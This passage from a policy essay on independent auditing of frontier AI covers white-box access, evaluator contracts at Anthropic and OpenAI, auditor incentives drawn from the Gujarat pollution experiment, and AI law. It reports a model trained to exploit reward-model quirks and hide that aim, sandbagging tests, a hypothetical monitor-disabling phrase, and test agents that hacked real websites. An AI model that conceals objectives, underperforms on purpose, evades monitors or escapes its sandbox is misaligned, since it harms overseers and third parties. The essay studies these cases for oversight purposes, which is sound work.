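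An auditor who can only query the model has to guess which prompts will make it fail. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, so guessing covers almost none of them. An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would shift the output. The auditor can follow these gradients step by step to search for a prompt that makes the model misbehave.

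Queries also test the whole product at once. If a filter catches Heron's attack code before the user sees it, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model refused. When a query exposes a fault, the output gives few clues to the cause, so the auditor can't say much about how to fix it or where else it might appear.

Companies object that deeper access endangers trade secrets and security. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work with a model's internals without taking a copy. A company can let them run approved analyses remotely or work in a secure room on its premises, under contracts that penalise leaks. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had and what methods they used.

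The paper argues convincingly that deeper access permits tests that queries do not. It does not show how much more auditors would find in practice, because it draws mainly on research into separate techniques and does not compare whole audits. An experiment at Anthropic the following year made such a comparison on a small scale.

### The search for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model an objective and asked teams who had not been told the objective to identify it. The objective concerned reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents claiming that these graders had odd preferences, for example for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these preferences. The model also exploited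 others that it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired the general aim of pleasing graders. Further training taught it not to admit this when asked.

Four teams had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model, had no training data, and failed to find the objective.

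The successful teams questioned the model in unusual ways, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that often correspond to recognisable concepts. These methods support one another. For example, if a team notices that a concept related to graders is active when the model writes a recipe, it can search the training data for that concept and find the invented documents.

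The result fits the argument for deeper access, but it is weak evidence for it. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the chance that it would be the team with less access was still one in four. That team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so nobody can tell from its failure which mattered more.

The planted objective was probably easier to find than a natural one would be, because the training data contained documents that practically spelled it out. An aim that arose by accident would not be explained in this way. The teams also knew they were in an exercise with something to find, and the exercise included no model without a planted objective to show how often they would have raised a false alarm. In the sandbagging contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, the blue team could examine the models' internal activity and still suspected all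 three honest models. Deep access seems to be necessary for some findings, but auditors who have it can still be wrong.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside the laboratories, and on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them. Ten days later OpenAI said that outsiders would assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

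The table compares the two arrangements that have the most published detail. Anthropic's terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Apollo's terms come from statements that thezvi quotes and from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

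| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models and versions from training, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
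| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI chooses the staff |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

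METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may loosen SecureBio's terms after the review, but for now it can stop SecureBio from publishing its findings in one of the areas where a mistake could kill the most people.

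OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different task. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It can sample versions of the model from that run, read records of the model's attempts and of the monitoring, and set its own priorities within the run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's work seems closer to consultancy than to an audit, because it will study models' internal activity during training mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

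### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

OpenAI says its assessors receive some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and conversations with engineers. It sets access according to what each assessment needs. It describes the agreements as a first phase and links them to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that it and other companies signed in September. Narrow tasks have practical advantages, since six people with four months to check four specific claims may learn more than they would with unrestricted access and no specific task.

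Critics say the terms fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had offered. Mother Jones adds that Transluce can see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral party, but these criticisms rest on terms that OpenAI and its assessors published. Thezvi welcomed the agreements and thought the four assessors were well chosen, but also concluded that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge.

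The critics are right about the current terms. An employee who finds something odd in one training run can usually ask a colleague about the previous run. An Apollo evaluator may need OpenAI's approval both to see the records and to speak to the employee. This difference matters most when evaluators need to investigate something that nobody anticipated when they agreed the scope. OpenAI could still keep its promise by widening access in a later phase.

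Anthropic's terms are closer to employee access, but the company still withholds some information, including model architecture. This matters because METR relies heavily on models' written reasoning, and a model's architecture affects how much of its reasoning has to appear in writing. If Anthropic changed the architecture so that a model could do more of its thinking internally, METR would need to know.

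### Approval, redaction and attestation

Until this autumn, evaluators usually published with the company's permission. OpenAI's contracts, excerpts of which it released in November 2025, require outside testers to get written approval before publishing their work. The contracts treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, so a tester who saw such a model attempt sabotage could not describe the attempt without consent. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

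METR said in a note to its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone at the company's request. METR still thought the evaluation was worthwhile, and considered it reasonable for a developer to check that a report gave away no sensitive technical details.

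A company's power to veto publication can distort what the public learns. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 audits and find a serious fault in 20 of them, and companies block 15 of those reports. The public sees 85 reports, of which five, or about 6%, describe a serious fault. Even if every published report is honest, serious faults will look less than a third as common as they are. Announcing each audit when it begins would at least let outsiders count the missing reports.

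A veto can also affect how evaluators write. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research planned a two-day visit to examine OpenAI's records. The work took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclosed that a fear of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

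The same article cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over embedded evaluators on 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had become more open. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

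*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* brings together METR's own proposals, made on 14 October. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because an engineer is unlikely to tell an auditor that a test was careless if a manager is listening. One measure discussed in the autumn talks would have made such conversations harder by having company employees observe embedded teams as they worked.

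Redactions are easier to trust when the auditor has read the full text. For its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted version and judged the company's redactions on four criteria, including their scope. Readers cannot see what Anthropic removed, but they can learn whether an outside reviewer thought the removals were justified. An evaluator can also list the kinds of material withheld. Lucas Sato of METR did this for METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, listing details of OpenAI's "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report.

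Under a more unusual condition in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose a Heron engineer tells the auditor that the password test used an old version of the model. If the logs confirm this, the auditor can publish it. If the logs are missing, the auditor can publish it only if the company formally attests to it. This rule protects the company from rumours and gives readers a statement for which they can hold the company responsible. But it also lets the company keep an employee's account out of the report when no document supports it. Readers would learn only that the company had declined to attest to something. It would be fairer to let the auditor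 describe the disputed subject and print the company's denial next to it.

### The dismissal of three researchers

Interviews are of little use to auditors if employees fear the consequences of speaking openly. On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the violations included work involving an outside evaluation organisation. The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety or alignment, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

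Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR for that investigation. In statements reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he said the company told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang thought colleagues would conclude that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

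OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said that the company was still committed to bringing in outside assessors. Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the case to withdraw from METR, but the following month it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

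Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it cannot disclose without exposing the same confidential information, and the researchers cannot prove that they leaked nothing. But whichever account is true, the case could discourage staff from speaking to evaluators, because an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it. A company that wants useful interviews could tell its staff in writing what they may discuss with an auditor, and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to that.

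### Secrecy that protects and secrecy that hides

Some findings would be dangerous to publish. If an auditor discovers a phrase that switches off Heron's monitor, publishing the phrase would help people misuse the model. The auditor can instead report that the monitor was disabled in under a day and that the company has since fixed the fault. This shows readers how weak the monitor was while giving attackers little help.

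Giving auditors access also carries risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the intended limits of a hacking test, and some such tests use lowered safeguards. An auditor with a copy of the weights would be another target for thieves, which is a good reason to have auditors work on the developer's systems instead. Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, partly to limit how much any one insider knows.

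*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that external evaluations need to protect both the company's model and the evaluator's tests. A company that saw the questions in advance could train its model on them. Embedding evaluators in the company makes the tests harder to protect, because running a test on the company's hardware may reveal it. The paper explores cryptographic and hardware methods that would let a test run without either side seeing the other's material.

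Trade secrets are the difficult case, because the same document can be valuable to a rival and important evidence of risk. The rules for grading a training run, for example, might show both how OpenAI makes its models good at programming and whether it taught them to cheat. If the auditor reads the rules and publishes only the conclusion, rivals don't learn the secret, but readers have to trust the auditor. The decision to redact a detail should depend on the harm publishing it would do. One useful test is whether the company would want the same detail removed from a favourable report.

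The public has even less protection when no auditor is present. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed out in August that people knew about the summer's incidents only because the companies had chosen to disclose them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have found out. A right to publish would not have helped an evaluator who never saw the logs. Auditors therefore need to see the original records of serious incidents, and a company that withholds part of them should have to let the auditor say so.

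## Who audits, who pays and who oversees the auditors

An auditor with full access and the right to publish may still have reasons to judge a company leniently. The company might be the auditor's largest client, the likely next employer of its staff, or its only source of access to the next model it wants to study. The fifth premise therefore also depends on who chooses the auditors, who pays them and who checks their work.

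### What makes an auditor independent

The most obvious conflicts of interest are financial. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. NPR reported that Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's tools to businesses, and that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 200 researchers eventually signed, would rule out such an arrangement if the other business is significant. It also says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, or make any reward depend on the findings.

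An evaluator can depend on AI companies even if they don't pay it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

The choice of auditor matters as much as the payment. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A company that chooses its evaluator can pick the one whose methods are least likely to find a problem, without pressuring anyone. The prospect of future work then influences the evaluator it picks. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

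Staff also move between companies and evaluators. Under the Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest and working conditions. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces shared donors and former colleagues among the Forum's twelve members. The head of one organisation it examines, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

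Bak-Coleman concludes that companies have clearly captured these evaluations, but shared donors and past jobs don't prove that. Few people learn to test frontier models outside these companies, and a former employee may be a company's harshest critic. A pending job offer is more serious because it gives an evaluator a personal stake in the result while they are still writing the report. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, although these would keep some of the few qualified people from work they could do.

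The remaining part of independence is editorial control, which Anthropic gives to evaluators it has worked with before but not yet to new ones.

### Why a paying client gets a milder report

Suppose that an honest but unwelcome report would cost an auditor *L* in future profits, because the client would go elsewhere and other clients would hear about it. If the auditor softens the report, someone finds out with probability *q*, and the auditor then loses *P* in fines, lost accreditation and damage to its name. Softening the report pays when

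*L* > *q* × *P*

If *L* is $2 million and the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty must be at least $40 million to remove the temptation. If the chance of discovery is 20%, $10 million is enough. If the client has no say in who audits it next, *L* falls towards zero and a modest penalty is enough.

Auditors don't have to make this calculation consciously. Some psychologists argue that people who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial even if they want to. Threats of punishment may do little to reduce a bias the auditor hasn't noticed.

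The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the best-known case of an auditor with a conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the firm earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it was auditing, and ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

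Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because bond sellers paid for the ratings and could shop around for a good one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of the effect. One found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors, and found that the ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

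American reforms after these scandals created a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell, but companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested one.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, the plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board. The rules included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The board recertified auditors every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify anyone who filed a false report.

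But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to randomly divide 473 plants between the old system and a reformed one, which ran for two years from 2009. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, giving the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

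Towards the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
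| Dust readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, while rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported dust readings just under the limit for too many plants. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more pollution in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the reform.

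Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, a fall of 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also affect the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

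The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the new pay had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, a plant could still pay its assigned auditor on the side, and auditors could still win business by being lenient if plants chose them.

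The state adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), it introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015 but had not started on-site rechecks four years later. Officials gave no reason, but cost and the influence of existing auditors may have contributed. Two other states considered the reform but made no changes.

### What carries over to AI

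The experiment is good evidence that auditors' accuracy depends on their incentives, and that certification and rotation can fail if the client still chooses and pays the auditor. Both findings should apply to AI. Rechecks are harder to apply, because a dust reading has a true value that a second person can measure with the same equipment a few days later. An AI auditor can repeat a test, check a log or confirm which version of a model the company used. But two honest auditors could reach different judgements about whether Heron's testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities.

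A partial substitute would be to give auditors problems with known answers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. An overseer of AI auditors could plant a fault in a model, much as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective, or a false entry in a test log, and record how many auditors report it. This would measure skill, but it would measure honesty only if the auditors didn't know which audits contained a plant. Keeping this from them would require the company's cooperation.

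The number of available auditors also differs. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked on the plants in the study, so the board could have removed a bad one and replaced it. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and a regulator might hesitate to ban an auditor if nobody could replace it.

### Who should pay and who should choose

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so even the smallest contribution would cover several. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled payment.

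A pool prevents any one company from rewarding a lenient auditor. But the companies may share an interest in lenient audits, and if contributions are voluntary, they can threaten to withdraw them. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund but suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. If each company still chose its own auditor, a pool would leave *L* largely unchanged, since a harsh auditor could still lose the next contract.

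A compulsory levy would remove the threat of developers withdrawing their funding. But it needs a law, and the legislature could cut the rate under pressure from the industry. Basing the levy on total computing spending would be fairer than basing it on capital spending, which may be low for a developer that rents its computers.

If a regulator assigned the auditors, companies could no longer shop for a favourable one. The main argument against this is that evaluators specialise, so a random draw might send biologists to examine Heron's hacking ability. The regulator could instead draw from a shortlist of teams with the relevant skills and let the company object only for stated reasons, such as a security risk.

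Trade secrets complicate this further, because every new auditor learns some of them. Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect secrets but leave fewer auditors available. It would also make it harder to embed several organisations in each company, which the open letter recommends so that the public can see where those organisations disagree.

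Koivula and Tlaie also want companies to change assessors after a set period, as British rules require of listed companies. A new auditor may notice what the old one had stopped questioning, but it needs time to learn how the company works. Rotation also achieves little if the client chooses the replacement, as Gujarat's original three-year limit showed.

### Who should check the auditors

Accreditation would give regulators a list of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers, with endorsements for specialties, so that a team qualified to assess biological risks could not present itself as expert in computer security. But accreditation mainly tests qualifications, and Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite having degrees in the right subjects. Strict requirements could also protect established evaluators from newcomers when nobody yet knows which methods are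 best.

An overseer would examine the auditors' work. The American model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002. It decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Such a body could compare reports across the industry and notice, for instance, if one auditor never finds problems.

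In the inequality above, an overseer raises the chance of discovery and the penalty, but it doesn't reduce what an honest auditor stands to lose. After the 2002 reform, companies still chose their own auditors, and Congress did not adopt mandatory rotation even though three former heads of the securities regulator had testified in favor of it. An AI overseer would also need staff who can tell a careful audit from a careless one, and it would compete with both the auditors and the companies to hire them.

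For now, evaluators write most of their own rules. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, is also head of governance at Transluce, one of the four organisations assessing OpenAI. Evaluators are well placed to draft a first standard because they know where companies obstruct them, but they should not make the final decision on whether their own work meets it.

Governments could instead do the evaluations themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute already does for some models. A public body needs no fees from AI companies and could use classified information about threats. However, it may struggle to match the companies' salaries, and a government that wants its own AI industry to outcompete others may not welcome unfavourable results. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move fast enough.

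*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion report, gives preliminary results from a second experiment in Gujarat, which doubled government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought this was because the threat of sanctions was still several steps removed from an inspection. More government evaluators would likewise have limited effect if their findings had no consequences.

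The best-supported arrangement for AI would combine a levy, assignment from a shortlist of accredited auditors, and a public body that rechecks a random sample of their work. It comes closest to the package that worked in Gujarat and would need fewer government experts than a fully public system. Nobody has tried it on AI companies, and Gujarat's experience suggests that rechecks are the part a government is most likely to drop.

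### Staff, money and time

Any of these arrangements needs far more evaluators than exist today. METR, one of the best funded, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to develop auditing standards, had raised $7.5 million by January of the $13 million it needed to employ 14 people for two years. The $13 million budget comes to about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, METR's commitments would pay for roughly 150 years of one person's work. The true figure is probably lower, because testing models also requires a lot of computing.

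Much of this money comes from donors, which avoids fees from the companies, but donors have interests of their own. AVERI's backers include current and former employees of frontier developers and a specialist AI insurer that wants auditors to check compliance with its standards.

More money would not immediately produce more auditors, because the work requires both technical skill and knowledge of governance, and the companies being audited often hire away the few people who have both. Brundage suggests combining staff from accounting firms, security testers, safety non-profits and universities. Such a team could cover the necessary skills, though its members would need time to learn to work together.

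Evaluators often have too little time. SecureBio agreed to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in five business days but received four, according to NPR, and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A regulator could solve this problem more cheaply than it could solve the shortage of staff, by setting a minimum evaluation period that starts when the evaluator has working access.

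Auditors are short of time and people, so they delegate work to AI. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, saying that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If the agents run on the audited company's own models, the auditor also has to consider whether the agents would report misbehaviour by a model like themselves.

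### Protection for testers and whistleblowers

Some of the most independent testers have no contract with the company. They investigate public products on their own initiative, so the company can't choose them or promise them future work. But they could face a lawsuit or be banned from the product. At a workshop in October 2024, summarised on the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker, many speakers called for safe harbours, meaning rules that protect testers who act in good faith. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind pointed out that security testers have established procedures for reporting a software flaw, but someone who finds a flaw in an AI model may not know whom to tell. The flaw could affect every business that has built a product on the model.

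The main worry is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only testers who follow established practices, which might include reporting a flaw privately first and not collecting other people's data. They would also draft the rules so that someone remains liable if a test causes harm.

Whistleblowers need different protection because they risk their jobs. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. The same channel should be open to company staff. If a regulator could lawfully receive trade secrets, employees could take their concerns to it instead of the press.

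### When a test reaches real systems

Tests can themselves cause harm. In 2026, AI agents undergoing hacking tests attacked real business and government websites. METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had taken part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

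The same could happen at an outside evaluator with fewer security staff. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and others later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A test facility therefore needs protection against outside attackers as well as containment for the agents it tests.

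A safe facility would cut off internet access by default and let agents attack only systems the evaluator owns. Monitoring would run where the agents could not reach it, and someone on duty would have the authority to stop the test. Before using the facility for a dangerous model, the evaluator would hire people to try to break out of it. An accrediting body could require all this, and could also require evaluators to warn anyone whose systems an agent reaches.

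Isolation makes tests less realistic, and a model may detect that its internet access is simulated. Testers can reduce the problem by building larger simulated networks, but small evaluators cannot afford them. A levy could pay for a shared facility, although the facility would need very strong security because it would hold several companies' most dangerous models.

### The risk of false comfort

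A weak audit may be worse than none if people trust it too much. Investors, for example, relied on credit ratings that turned out to be worth little. Bauer-Kahan worries that AI companies may have their models tested mainly to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that organisations required to undergo an assessment tend to do the minimum needed to comply.

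Graded assurance reduces this risk by making a report's limits part of its conclusion. The sentence "Independent experts audited Heron" doesn't show how thorough the audit was. The report is much harder to mistake for a guarantee if it states that the audit was at level AAL-1 and that the auditor had three weeks, saw no training data and took the company's word about its monitoring. SecureBio's disclosure about Astra similarly states that the evaluators had four days.

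Most people will see only a headline, however, and companies will quote the most favourable sentence. Regulators can guard against this by making the legal effect of an audit depend on its level. If the law required AAL-2 for a model above a threshold, an AAL-1 audit could still justify blocking the release but never approving it.

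## How evaluations and audits are written into law

The sixth premise is that a failure has consequences, because someone has the power and the will to stop or penalise a developer. Only the law can give outsiders that power over an unwilling company. By the start of December 2026, the European Union and several American states had passed laws on frontier AI. The American laws mostly require a company to describe its tests, and they let the company decide whether to release a model.

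### Four legal designs

A duty to disclose tests requires the maker of the hypothetical model Heron to publish how it looks for dangerous abilities and what it found. If the company reports that Heron broke into the simulated network in 14 of 40 attempts, it has complied and can release Heron the same day. Customers, journalists and investors can react to the result, but a company that tests less has less to disclose.

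A duty to test closes that loophole, because the law names the dangers and the company must test for them even if it would prefer not to know the results. The company still designs the test, grades it and interprets the result.

If the law requires an audit, an outsider checks that work and would discover that Heron's password test used an old version of the model. The effect depends on who receives the auditor's report. If it goes only to the company's board, the board can still release Heron.

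Under an approval rule, a company cannot release a model, or train it further, until a regulator accepts its evidence, so any doubt delays the model. A weaker version lets the company go ahead unless the regulator objects within, say, 60 days. An understaffed regulator would then let models through because it had not read the files in time.

A faulty test does more harm when more legal consequences depend on its result. Under a disclosure law, a faulty benchmark misinforms people, but no decision follows automatically from it. Under an approval law, it could keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one onto it. This is a reason for legislators to start with disclosure while the tests are poor. However, a disclosure law cannot stop a company from releasing a model after honestly reporting a danger.

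### The laws at the start of December 2026

The table compares the main laws with one bill and one voluntary agreement.

| Instrument | Who it covers | What it requires | Who verifies | Can a bad finding stop training or release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluations, including adversarial tests, and measures to reduce the risks | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; the European Commission if it chooses | The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market |
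| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties for those above $500 million in revenue | A published risk framework, which the developer must follow, and incident reports | No compulsory outside check | No |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration and independence; no new tests for developers | A registered auditor, if a developer hires one | No |
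| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety disclosures and incident reports | A state office oversees the disclosures | No approval before release |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Safeguards against severe risks | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The audit follows the calendar and does not wait for a release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, with the changes outlined in November) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Risk plans, model information and incident reports | Licensed private verifiers | Officials could order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards |
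| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls | An outside auditor and a board committee | Only if the company agrees |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering every step from testing a model to acting on the results. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can first demand documents. If these do not settle whether a developer has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or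 recall the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

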